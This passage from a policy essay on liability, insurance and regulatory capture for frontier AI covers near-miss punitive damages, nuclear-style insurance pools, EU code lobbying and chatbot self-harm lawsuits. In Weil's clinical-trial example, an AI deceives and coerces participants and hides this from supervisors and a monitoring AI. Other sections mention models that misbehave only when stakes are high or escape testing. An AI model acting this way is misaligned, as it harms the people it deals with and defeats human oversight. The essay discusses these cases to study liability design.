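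In 1980 the Supreme Court of California found a way around this problem for women injured by DES, a drug that many companies had made in identical form. It let the women sue the makers without identifying which one had made the drug that injured them, and each maker paid according to its market share. Courts have rarely extended this rule to other products. The rule would also work less well for AI, because models differ. A developer that had trained its model to refuse such requests would pay as much as a competitor with the same market share that hadn't.

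Another causal problem arises when AI makes a common harm somewhat more common. Suppose 10% of teenagers would suffer from depression anyway, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 13%. The chatbot causes three in every 13 cases among heavy users, or 23%. No single teenager can show from these figures that the chatbot probably caused their depression, so the developer may owe nothing even if the chatbot has harmed thousands of people. An agency that trusted the same statistics could require the developer to change the product.

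Some losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit. If a shopping agent overcharges 10 million people by $5 each, the total is $50 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $5. In the United States, one person can bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. Many companies prevent this with terms of service that require each customer to bring an individual claim in private arbitration.

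Other harms don't give anyone a legal claim. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, expects that victims of AI-assisted misinformation or election interference will rarely be able to sue. He also gives examples of harm too remote from the developer's decision to create liability. If Meta publishes a model and a terrorist group modifies it to build a biological weapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. But suppose Chinese companies learn from the model, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system causes an accident. Weil thinks no court would hold Meta responsible, and suggests that open release may need direct regulation.

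A payment matters less to a company the longer it is delayed. A company that expects a 10% annual return on its money treats $100 million due in fifteen years as a cost of about $24 million today. Documents and witnesses also disappear over time, and the deadline to sue may pass before the victims know what happened to them.

An American victim can sue a foreign developer but may be unable to collect if the developer has no property in the United States. Strict liability in one country could also push developers to move to another. A treaty under which countries enforced one another's judgments would help with both problems, though Weil concedes that one between the United States and China may not be feasible. Governments are even harder to hold liable. The law shields many of them from lawsuits, and Weil points out that officials respond more to political pressure than to damages paid from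 the public budget. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its effect on those companies.

Finally, an AI catastrophe could be so destructive that no court would be able to hear the case. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for. Ordinary damages give a developer no additional reason to avoid harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it, whether the catastrophe costs $100 billion or ends civilisation.

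### Charging for the catastrophe that didn't happen

Nobody can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so Weil would make developers pay for the risk earlier. He proposes punitive damages in near-miss cases, where a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and has trouble finding volunteers. It tricks and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system monitoring it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that releasing the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Punitive damages would therefore be 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion, and each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million of that in addition to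 the $100,000.

The punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the compensation and held that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. At nine to one, the participants in the example could collect $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what he thinks the developer should pay.

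Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more than it did. This reasoning seems to fit a near miss well. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. In earlier cases, the court had counted only potential harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of the trillion-dollar loss in Weil's example would fall on people who had nothing to do with the clinical trial.

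State courts or legislatures could drop the rule that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, as Weil suggests, but they can't change the constitutional limits on those damages. A legislature could instead have the developer pay the $2 billion to the state as a civil penalty, which would avoid the problem of compensating 100 people for a risk to everyone. The developer would probably challenge the penalty under the constitutional ban on excessive fines. This would also be public enforcement, because an official would decide whether to bring the case.

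The $2 billion is high enough only if every dangerous release leads to a successful near-miss case. If some don't, the award has to rise to compensate, just as courts would have to double damages if half of all victims never sued. The figures in this table extend Weil's example and are not his own.

| Dangerous releases that lead to a case | Punitive damages needed | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|
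| All | $2 billion | 200 to 1 |
| One in ten | $20 billion | 2,000 to 1 |
| One in a hundred | $200 billion | 20,000 to 1 |

If one release in ten leads to a case, a $20 billion award produces the same average charge of $2 billion per release. But many developers couldn't pay $20 billion, so the proposal would run into the asset limit it was meant to get around. And if no smaller accident happens before a catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which a court could award the money. Weil accepts that near-miss damages would fail in that situation. He also accepts that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect either problem. The second problem worries me more with a system that behaves well until it has the chance to do something worse than with the clinical trial, because only the clinical trial would lead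 to a court case.

Training a system to stop making small mistakes, for example, might leave untouched a tendency to misbehave only when the stakes are high.

Someone also has to estimate the 0.2%. The developer has the most evidence and the strongest reason to give a low number, while the participants' experts will look for a high one. The accident helps the jury somewhat, because it proves the system was willing to deceive people and able to fool its monitor. But Weil himself says the system may have had narrow goals or a poor understanding of its situation, and a jury can't easily tell how much either limited the danger. If the jury settles on 0.02%, the damages fall to $200 million, and at 2% they rise to $20 billion. There is no record of past catastrophes to show which figure is closest.

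A tenfold error in estimating the risk doesn't always matter. If a $20 million precaution would halve the risk, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm if the risk is 0.2% and $100 million if it is 0.02%, so the developer should buy it either way. The error matters much more when deciding whether to release the system. A release worth $500 million makes sense if the expected harm is $200 million, but not if it is $2 billion. A licensing agency would also have difficulty estimating the risk, but it could compare near misses from several developers and publish a range of estimates before release.

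### Would insurers make developers safer?

Weil's compulsory insurance would charge a developer for risk before release. It could also create moral hazard, making the developer less careful because the insurer would pay for accidents.

Suppose the law requires the developer worth $2 billion to insure against the full $10 billion of damage. An insurer that can check the model would charge at least $100 million without the $50 million precaution and very little with it, so the developer would take the precaution. If the insurer can't check, it would charge the same price either way, and the developer would take no precautions. The developer would then be less careful than if it had no insurance, because it would have spent up to $20 million to protect itself.

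*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) models how insurance affects the care a firm takes. The model starts with a firm that takes the right amount of care, then adds factors that move real firms away from that level, such as limited assets, competition, hope of a government bailout or overconfidence. Insurance adds moral hazard, which grows with the amount of cover. The insurer can counter this by making the firm pay part of each loss, basing the premium on the firm's own record, inspecting the firm, or refusing cover unless it follows certain practices. Insurers can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurance makes the firm safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

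Insurers have a mixed record on safety. Trout cites some that enforced private safety codes and spread good practices, and others that underpriced coverage to win customers or encouraged them to comply only superficially and hide information. The model predicts the smallest benefit for minor risks and for products that hurt their own buyers, because customers already punish careless sellers there. It predicts more benefit for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, who can't take their business elsewhere.

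Trout argues that frontier AI has many of the problems that an insurer might correct. Developers are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and the safety research each company pays for also helps its rivals. One company's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives every developer an interest in how careful the others are. Trout concludes that the best arrangement would be a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, covering the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally, it would be a mutual, owned by its customers.

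Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear by itself and recommends a legal requirement to buy cover for catastrophes only, since a requirement that also covered routine accidents would work less well. Trout would also forbid developers from relying on a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns, because a captive would keep the loss within the company. The scheme would work best if the law made developers liable without proof of fault or made one party responsible for all the damage. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although it didn't fund the research.

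A single insurer would have no competitors undercutting it, so it could charge for the real risk and turn away a reckless developer. It could also learn from every developer's near misses. But if five developers owned it, they might agree on lax standards, and a sixth might find it hard to get cover. A court or an agency would have to watch for both problems. The insurer also couldn't pay for the worst cases. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024. That is less than the cost of the catastrophe in Weil's example, and the same capital has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

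Insurers have so far been cautious about AI. Many American insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026. Several large insurers had asked state regulators in 2025 for permission to use their own exclusions. When an insurer excludes such harm, its customer has to pay for any accident, which gives the customer a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of its assets. Other insurers sell cover for particular AI risks. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance since 2018 against AI systems that perform worse than their makers promised. Such cover is mostly for the routine losses that matter least in Trout's model. An insurer can price cover for a system that misreads 3% of invoices by testing it on a few thousand invoices, but it has no comparable way to price cover for an agent that might break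 out of its testing environment.

### The nuclear bargain

The United States has already required insurance for a rare and potentially enormous harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the operators of nuclear power plants buy insurance and in return capped what they would owe after an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the act as a possible model for AI.

The operator of each large nuclear plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. There are around 95 reactors, so the total available is roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims, but they have no guarantee of further money. In a serious accident the operators also give up many of their usual legal defences, so victims don't have to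 prove carelessness. The system has never had to pay out anything near $16 billion. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $70 million in payments.

Victims benefit from knowing that the first $16 billion is available. The shared payments also give each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose ratings the industry's mutual insurer considers when setting premiums. Trout wants a similar arrangement for AI.

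Weil opposes copying the nuclear bargain for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so regulators could require those methods while capped liability compensated victims. No such methods exist for frontier AI, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the whole risk of a catastrophe. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims and not to prevent harm.

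How much a cap would weaken prevention depends on the developer. A company worth $2 billion can't pay more than that, so a $16 billion cap wouldn't reduce its incentive to prevent harm, and compulsory insurance would add to that incentive. For Google, whose parent company is worth far more than $16 billion, the cap would remove the threat of having to pay more than that amount. But unlimited liability alone may not ensure that victims are paid. Japanese law set no cap on what the operator of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 disaster, but the company couldn't pay and the government had to provide the money. Congress could therefore keep the compulsory insurance and the shared payments but drop the cap, so that a rich developer remained liable for everything above the insured amount.

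The small number of companies is a bigger obstacle. Five frontier developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to reach the nuclear total. Because these developers compete with one another, while most nuclear operators sell electricity in different places, they might refuse to share the information that makes mutual inspection useful. Nuclear plants also worked in broadly similar ways for decades, so an inspector who learned what a safe reactor looked like in 1985 could still use most of that knowledge in 1995. An AI inspector's knowledge may be out of date within a year.

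### What only an agency can do

Insurance and near-miss damages would make some developers pay for risks that they can now ignore. They wouldn't help people who can't prove which model harmed them or whose harm the law doesn't recognise, and they wouldn't help with a catastrophe that comes without warning, unless an insurer foresees it. An agency can act in these cases because it doesn't need a plaintiff or an accident. It can require a test because of worrying statistics, or stop a release because a model has shown that it can hide what it is doing.

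Agency fines lack this advantage because they also come out of the company's assets, so a developer that can't pay damages won't fear a larger fine either. The useful powers let an agency act before release or order a company to change what it does. Such orders are also more likely than demands for payment to survive bankruptcy. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental order against a bankrupt company even though complying would use up money that creditors wanted. But in *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court treated a clean-up duty as an ordinary debt once the state was in effect asking only for money. The National Law Review uses both cases to explain why Kentucky's demand that Character.AI change its chatbots may survive when its demand for payment doesn't.

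A foreign developer with no assets a court could seize may still want American customers, so an agency could bar it from selling to them until it passed the required tests. That would not stop the developer from publishing a model that anyone could download, or from causing harm with a system it never sold. An agency also has little power over its own government's use of AI, particularly if the officials who run the systems outrank the ones who inspect them.

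## Do rules steer firms toward the demands of narrow groups?

An agency can act before anyone is harmed, so someone other than a victim has to tell it which risks to address. Critics of agency regulation expect that to be an organised group with something to gain.

Suppose an agency oversees the developer of the billing agent. An accountants' association persuades the agency to require that a licensed accountant approve every demand for payment. Publishers persuade it to require a record of every document used in training, and a large competitor persuades it to require a $2 million certificate from every developer, however small. A year later, seven of the developer's ten safety and compliance staff spend their days on these requirements, none of which would have saved the hospital's servers. The developer has also learned that it stays out of trouble by satisfying whoever influences the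 agency. Critics say that if the developer expected to pay for ruined servers instead, it would have those seven people looking for stray passwords.

Lobbying is one way rules could steer firms toward the demands of narrow groups. Firms can also shift their effort toward whatever an agency can measure, and officials who fear blame may demand too much caution.

### Organised groups against everyone else

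The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a rule would cost 100 million AI users $3 each and raise the profits of five developers by $40 million each. The users would lose $300 million and the companies would gain $200 million, leaving society $100 million worse off. But no user has much reason to fight over $3, especially when other people's efforts would protect them anyway. Each company could spend several million dollars on lobbyists and still profit from the rule.

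George Stigler applied similar reasoning to agencies in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can give them benefits they can't get in the market, such as protection from new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator's decisions shift toward the interests of an organised group. Frontier AI has three features that, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), increase this danger: the technology changes fast, the industry knows more than its regulator, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

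Ball points out that technology companies, unlike Stigler's airlines, have seldom lobbied for strict rules on newcomers in recent decades. He worries at least as much about groups outside the industry. AI threatens the income of teachers, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, which are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single regulator of general-purpose AI would give them all one "chokepoint" at which to slow it down. Ball cites a Nevada bill that would have required a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with that profession's work.

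Ball thinks legislatures should settle conflicts between one group's income and everyone's benefit, because weighing the two is a political choice rather than a technical one. That is a good reason not to give an agency a vague mandate, but lobbyists can press legislators too.

### Effort moves to what the agency can check

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when someone has two tasks and an employer can measure only one. A strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less reason to spend time on anything the test leaves out.

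An AI developer has the same problem if an agency can check only part of its safety work. Suppose a team has 100 staff hours before a release. It can run the agency's standard test for stray passwords or look for failures nobody has thought of yet, work the agency cannot check. Suppose safety equals the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, because each kind of work makes the other more useful. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. If a rule makes the team spend 80 hours on the standard test, safety falls to 80 × 20 = 1,600, although the developer looks better to the agency.

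| | Hours on the checked task | Hours on the unchecked task | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer, no rule | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Careful developer, with the rule | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Careful developer, with the rule and 25 extra hours | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Careless developer, no rule | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Careless developer, with the rule | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |

Whether the rule does harm depends on what the developer would have done without it. A careful developer needs 25 more hours to return to its original level of safety. A careless developer that would have spent only 40 hours in total becomes four times as safe by this measure. Critics of regulation tend to think of careful developers, while supporters tend to think of careless ones, and the industry may contain both.

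Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests that an agency should sometimes reward the measured task less, so that developers don't neglect the one it can't see. It could set smaller fines for failing the password test, or judge the developer's whole safety plan. But a broad requirement can be too vague. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, predicts that overly vague regulation will lead officials to defer to standards the industry proposes, which would let companies decide what counts as compliance.

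Strict liability seems to avoid this problem, because a court makes the developer pay for the ruined servers whichever task it neglected. Negligence liability avoids it less fully. The jury looks at the developer's precautions, and those that leave records are the easiest to prove, so the developer still has some reason to prefer the standard test.

### Officials who fear blame

An agency might be too strict even if no one lobbied it. Drug approval is the usual example. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that injures people, newspapers can print the victims' photographs. If it delays a good drug by two years, people die of an illness they already had, and their families may never hear of the drug.

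Thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients each year, with little sign that the remaining drugs were better. Drug discovery slowed in Britain too, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall.

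People who lose from delay can organise as well. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency sped up. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees toward reviews in return for target dates. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the deadline affected the FDA's reviewers in the same way that the password test affected the developer's team.

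Fear of blame hasn't delayed frontier AI models in the United States, because no agency there has to approve them. An agency with that power would probably be most cautious just after an accident, but it would also constantly hear arguments against delay. Drug companies complain about delay too, but they can't usually claim that national security depends on approving their drugs. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Joni Ernst said the country must not fall behind China, and Rick Scott repeatedly made much the same point, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

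### What researchers have found about AI lobbying

A company can lobby hard and fail, or get what it wants because officials already agreed with it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), therefore call a policy captured only if industry influence produced it and it goes against the public interest. The paper cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry hired 85% of them, but by this definition such counts are very weak evidence of capture.

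Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts mentioned industry efforts to influence which issues policymakers consider, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Yet most did not think American AI policy had been captured. They mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none, the opposite of what Stigler's airlines wanted. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation, so they would have struggled to agree on which policies were against the public interest.

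Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They say policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but also that their study doesn't measure its extent. Two of the most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and alleged violations or disputed interpretations of existing law, neither of which requires a change in the rules.

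*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that written comments alone let companies capture an agency. The study examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies captured agencies by burying them in technical evidence, that evidence should appear in their comments. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses and relied more on legal and government sources. However, the study did not measure how officials used the comments, and companies that can arrange meetings with officials have less need to submit well-referenced comments.

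Research on other federal rules is mixed. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence through comments, but later studies with more data found that they did. One analysis of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they read it.

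A lack of visible lobbying doesn't prove that an agency is independent. In the model in *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025), an agency may adopt the industry's preferred policy before anyone lobbies it, if lobbying is easy for the industry and resisting is hard for the agency. The best evidence of influence would therefore be a specific request followed by a matching change in a draft, with no other good explanation for the change.

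### The European code of practice

The drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to providing evidence on this question. The AI Act sets out developers' duties in broad terms, and the code describes in detail how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary. Independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, with comments from roughly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners.

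*Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, and LobbyControl, gives the most detailed account of the lobbying. It reports that model developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting. The 350 or so other organisations had to submit questions before larger meetings, and participants voted on which ones to discuss. Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft. Google, however, complained to the European Commission that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

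In papers for EU governments, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words that the code stop treating "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as a risk that every developer had to assess. The second draft, of December 2024, included it among the compulsory risks, but the third, of March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for potential consideration. The companies also objected to proposed copyright duties. The second draft would have made them check whether outside datasets contained protected work, while the third reduced this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

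This is better evidence of influence than anything in the American studies, because the companies asked for particular changes and got them. But it doesn't prove that the requests caused the changes. The companies argued that the second draft went beyond the AI Act, and the drafters may have agreed. The Commission had also begun to promise lighter regulation for its own economic reasons. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) also reports a letter from the American government opposing the code, but the letter can't explain these changes, because it became public only in late April, after the third draft.

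In the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz, a former senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati described another source of pressure. They wrote that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest text, and that some people in the EU judged the code's success by how many of these companies signed. A company could therefore ask for weaker duties in return for its signature. The Commission could respond strongly by adopting the code anyway and making any company that refused to sign prove that it met the AI Act's requirements in some other way.

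The companies didn't get everything they wanted. After the third draft, a technology trade association complained on its blog, Project DisCo, that the drafting had gone "off track". The final code of July 2025 has five measures on copyright, including a duty to respect website owners' objections when collecting data, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral said they would sign, and that Meta refused.

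The final code requires all signatories to its safety chapter to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Someone who worries about the 80–20 split of staff hours might welcome the shorter list because it leaves more time for the worst dangers, but a person who has lost a job or a loan to a biased system would call it capture. We can learn from the drafting history who influenced the code, but not which of these two people is right about the public interest.

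### Colorado, the White House accord and Senator Hawley

Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies that used AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, test for bias and notify consumers. Civil rights and consumer groups had wanted such protections, while many technology companies thought the law was too burdensome. Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed reservations publicly, and the legislature postponed it before it took effect. In 2026 the state repealed it and adopted lighter disclosure rules for 2027. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, attributes the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges.

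The opponents got most of what they wanted. But a sentence in a newsletter doesn't show which company asked for which change, or whether legislators changed their votes because of lobbying, the risk of losing in court or the governor's original doubts. Ball had listed the Colorado law among measures that make companies follow extra procedures before anyone has been harmed. A critic like him could see the original law as a checklist that did little for safety, and a civil rights group could see the repeal as capture. The legislature passed both the original law and the repeal, so this case gives little support to the idea that moving a dispute from an agency to a legislature keeps organised groups out.

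On 29 September 2026, AI executives met President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson behind closed doors and signed a White House accord on "superintelligence". It says each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and describes the internal controls and audits it should have. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The next day, Senator Andy Kim said at the Senate hearing that the country couldn't rely on voluntary commitments, which might be "empty declarations".

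The public record shows that a private meeting ended in voluntary promises that suited both sides, but it doesn't show who persuaded whom. The result looks like successful lobbying, and the AI executives had access that their critics did not. But Trump had repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, so he may not have needed persuading. According to MeriTalk, several AI executives had publicly called for government regulation, so the accord was weaker than what they had asked for, though they may have said something different in private.

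Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, rejected proposals that would give AI companies an antitrust exemption and a role in drafting the rules. "No to them writing the regulations," he said. His worry is reasonable, because five developers that wrote their own rules might make them weak, or so expensive that a sixth couldn't afford to comply. But officials who refuse to listen to developers will write worse rules, because developers have most of the technical knowledge. Officials could take evidence from the companies, publish it and let others reply before writing the rules themselves.

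Hawley would prefer to make companies liable when they design their agents recklessly. Companies would be involved in that process too, because Congress would have to write the law and they would lobby over what "reckless" means. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of Congress about AI safety, and that it wanted federal legislation that would raise safety standards. The meetings are evidence of lobbying, but we would need the text of a law to tell whether it worked.

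### Are courts harder to capture?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think the tort system may be harder for an industry to capture than a central agency, because many courts in different states decide the cases. A lobbyist who wins over the head of an agency may affect every developer in the country, while winning over one judge has a much narrower effect. Jurors are even harder to influence, since they serve once and have no prospect of a job with the company they judged.

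But the people who bring lawsuits are a narrow group too. A lawyer who works for a third of the damages has to choose cases that pay. If the hospital's $4 million claim has a 60% chance of success, the lawyer expects a fee of $800,000 and can afford to spend $500,000 on the case. If a screening program wrongly rejects 2,000 tenants and each loses $3,000, their total loss is larger, at $6 million, but each case would earn the lawyer at most $1,000. No lawyer will take such small cases one at a time, so a developer worried about lawsuits will protect hospitals before it protects tenants. A jury also hears only from the two sides, not from users who would lose a useful feature if the hospital won.

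Having many courts can even help a plaintiff, who needs only one friendly court. In 2021, a single federal judge in Waco, Texas, received nearly a quarter of all new patent lawsuits in the United States. He had let patent lawyers know that he would welcome their cases, and a local rule allowed plaintiffs to choose him. His superiors ended the practice in 2022 by assigning the cases at random. Tort plaintiffs have less freedom to choose a court than patent owners had in Waco, but they also look for favourable ones.

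Companies also have advantages in court. A developer that faces the same legal question in fifty cases can settle those it might lose and appeal those it expects to win, so that the published decisions favour it. The hospital has only one case and just wants its $4 million. Many states also elect their judges, and both businesses and lawyers for injured people donate to their campaigns. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), a coal company was appealing a $50 million verdict in West Virginia. Its chief executive spent $3 million to help elect a judge to the state's highest court, and the judge then voted with the majority to overturn the verdict. The US Supreme Court ruled that the judge should have stepped aside.

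An industry can influence thousands of courts most effectively by lobbying a legislature. By the early 2000s, dozens of American cities had sued gun manufacturers over the criminal use of their products, but in 2005 Congress blocked most such suits. Doctors and insurers have won limits on malpractice damages in many states, usually over opposition from patients' lawyers. Similarly, the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the decision to the drive for less regulation, though it doesn't show that a particular company caused it.

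Dispersed courts therefore protect against quiet influence over individual decisions, but much less against a change in the law that they all have to apply. This protection matters most where judges are free to develop the law case by case. It would do little to protect a strict liability statute, because an organised industry could lobby the legislature before any court heard a case.

### When should a rule serve a particular group?

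Some demands from narrow groups can help to prevent harm. If an association of hospitals asked for a stray-password test, the test would help to prevent damage that its members would otherwise bear. Other groups can't protect themselves. A twelve-year-old can't vote, understand a chatbot's terms of service or hire a lawyer. The public has good reason to want a rule that makes the chatbot's developer take special care with children, even though the rule deliberately serves one group.

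Workers are a more complicated case. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring program may never learn of the bias, so a rule that makes employers disclose and monitor such programs protects people who would have little chance of discovering the harm themselves. Connecticut is introducing such requirements, according to Benesch. But a union might also ask for a ban on software that could replace its members. A legislature may decide to protect those jobs, but it would be protecting an income from competition at the expense of people who would have benefited from cheaper services. An agency charged with preventing accidents shouldn't make that choice in the name of safety.

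Many demands for rules have both public-spirited and self-interested support. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. A requirement that a doctor approve every AI diagnosis could have similarly mixed support. Suppose the doctors would catch 50 dangerous errors in every 10,000 diagnoses, at a cost of $1 million, while an independent test of the software would prevent 45 of those errors for $50,000. Choosing the doctors' review over the test would then cost another $950,000 and prevent five more errors. That might still be worth paying if the errors were fatal, but patients should know how much more they were paying to prevent those five errors.

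An agency can insist on seeing such a comparison before it adopts the rule. Its statute can make this easier by naming the people the agency should protect and the harm it should prevent. Officials with a duty to make AI "beneficial" could justify almost any rule, but they would find it hard to justify one that mainly helped publishers if their duty were to protect children from chatbots that encourage self-harm.

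## What have AI lawsuits and AI regulators changed so far?

The best-known lawsuits against AI companies are over claims that chatbots encouraged self-harm. Regulators have mostly acted on other problems, such as the use of personal data and missing age checks. We can still compare the two records on four measures: the time from the harm to a decision, the money the company paid, the changes it made to its product, and whether the outcome now binds other companies.

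### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, among other claims. She argued that the app's design had drawn her son into an emotional relationship with a chatbot and that the company had failed to warn of the danger.

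Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave its users a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the mass-marketed app as a product and let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged part in making it, according to a legal article on Mondaq.

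At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then give her a claim. Conway therefore didn't find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that she treated the app as a product because Garcia's complaint concerned specific design features. She said only that she wasn't yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but a federal trial judge's rulings don't bind them.

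Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with several other families' suits, ten months before the trial date, so no jury heard it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* also describes the settlement. The ruling had come 15 months after Sewell's death, and the settlement came 23 months after it. The amounts are secret, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

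### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They say that ChatGPT made their son emotionally dependent on it and gave him information about methods of suicide. They pleaded strict product liability and negligence, then amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct, which could bring punitive damages. OpenAI denies responsibility and said in its answer to the complaint that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

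More families sued, and in November 2025 lawyers asked California's courts to put the cases before a single judge. The request covered eight cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four based their negligence claims partly on California's statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. In February 2026 the court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco. One judge can now settle the legal questions they share, and the families can split the cost of discovery, which makes it easier to sue a company as rich as OpenAI.

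One of those questions is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has described it as a "software based service". If the court agreed, the Raines could still rely on their negligence claim, which doesn't require a product, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The National Law Review's view that the classification would decide the case therefore seems too strong.

One of the coordinated cases was brought on behalf of someone other than the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Like the hospital with the ruined servers, Adams was allegedly harmed by somebody else's use of the system. Soelberg's estate has sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 a judge there let that suit continue alongside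 the state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

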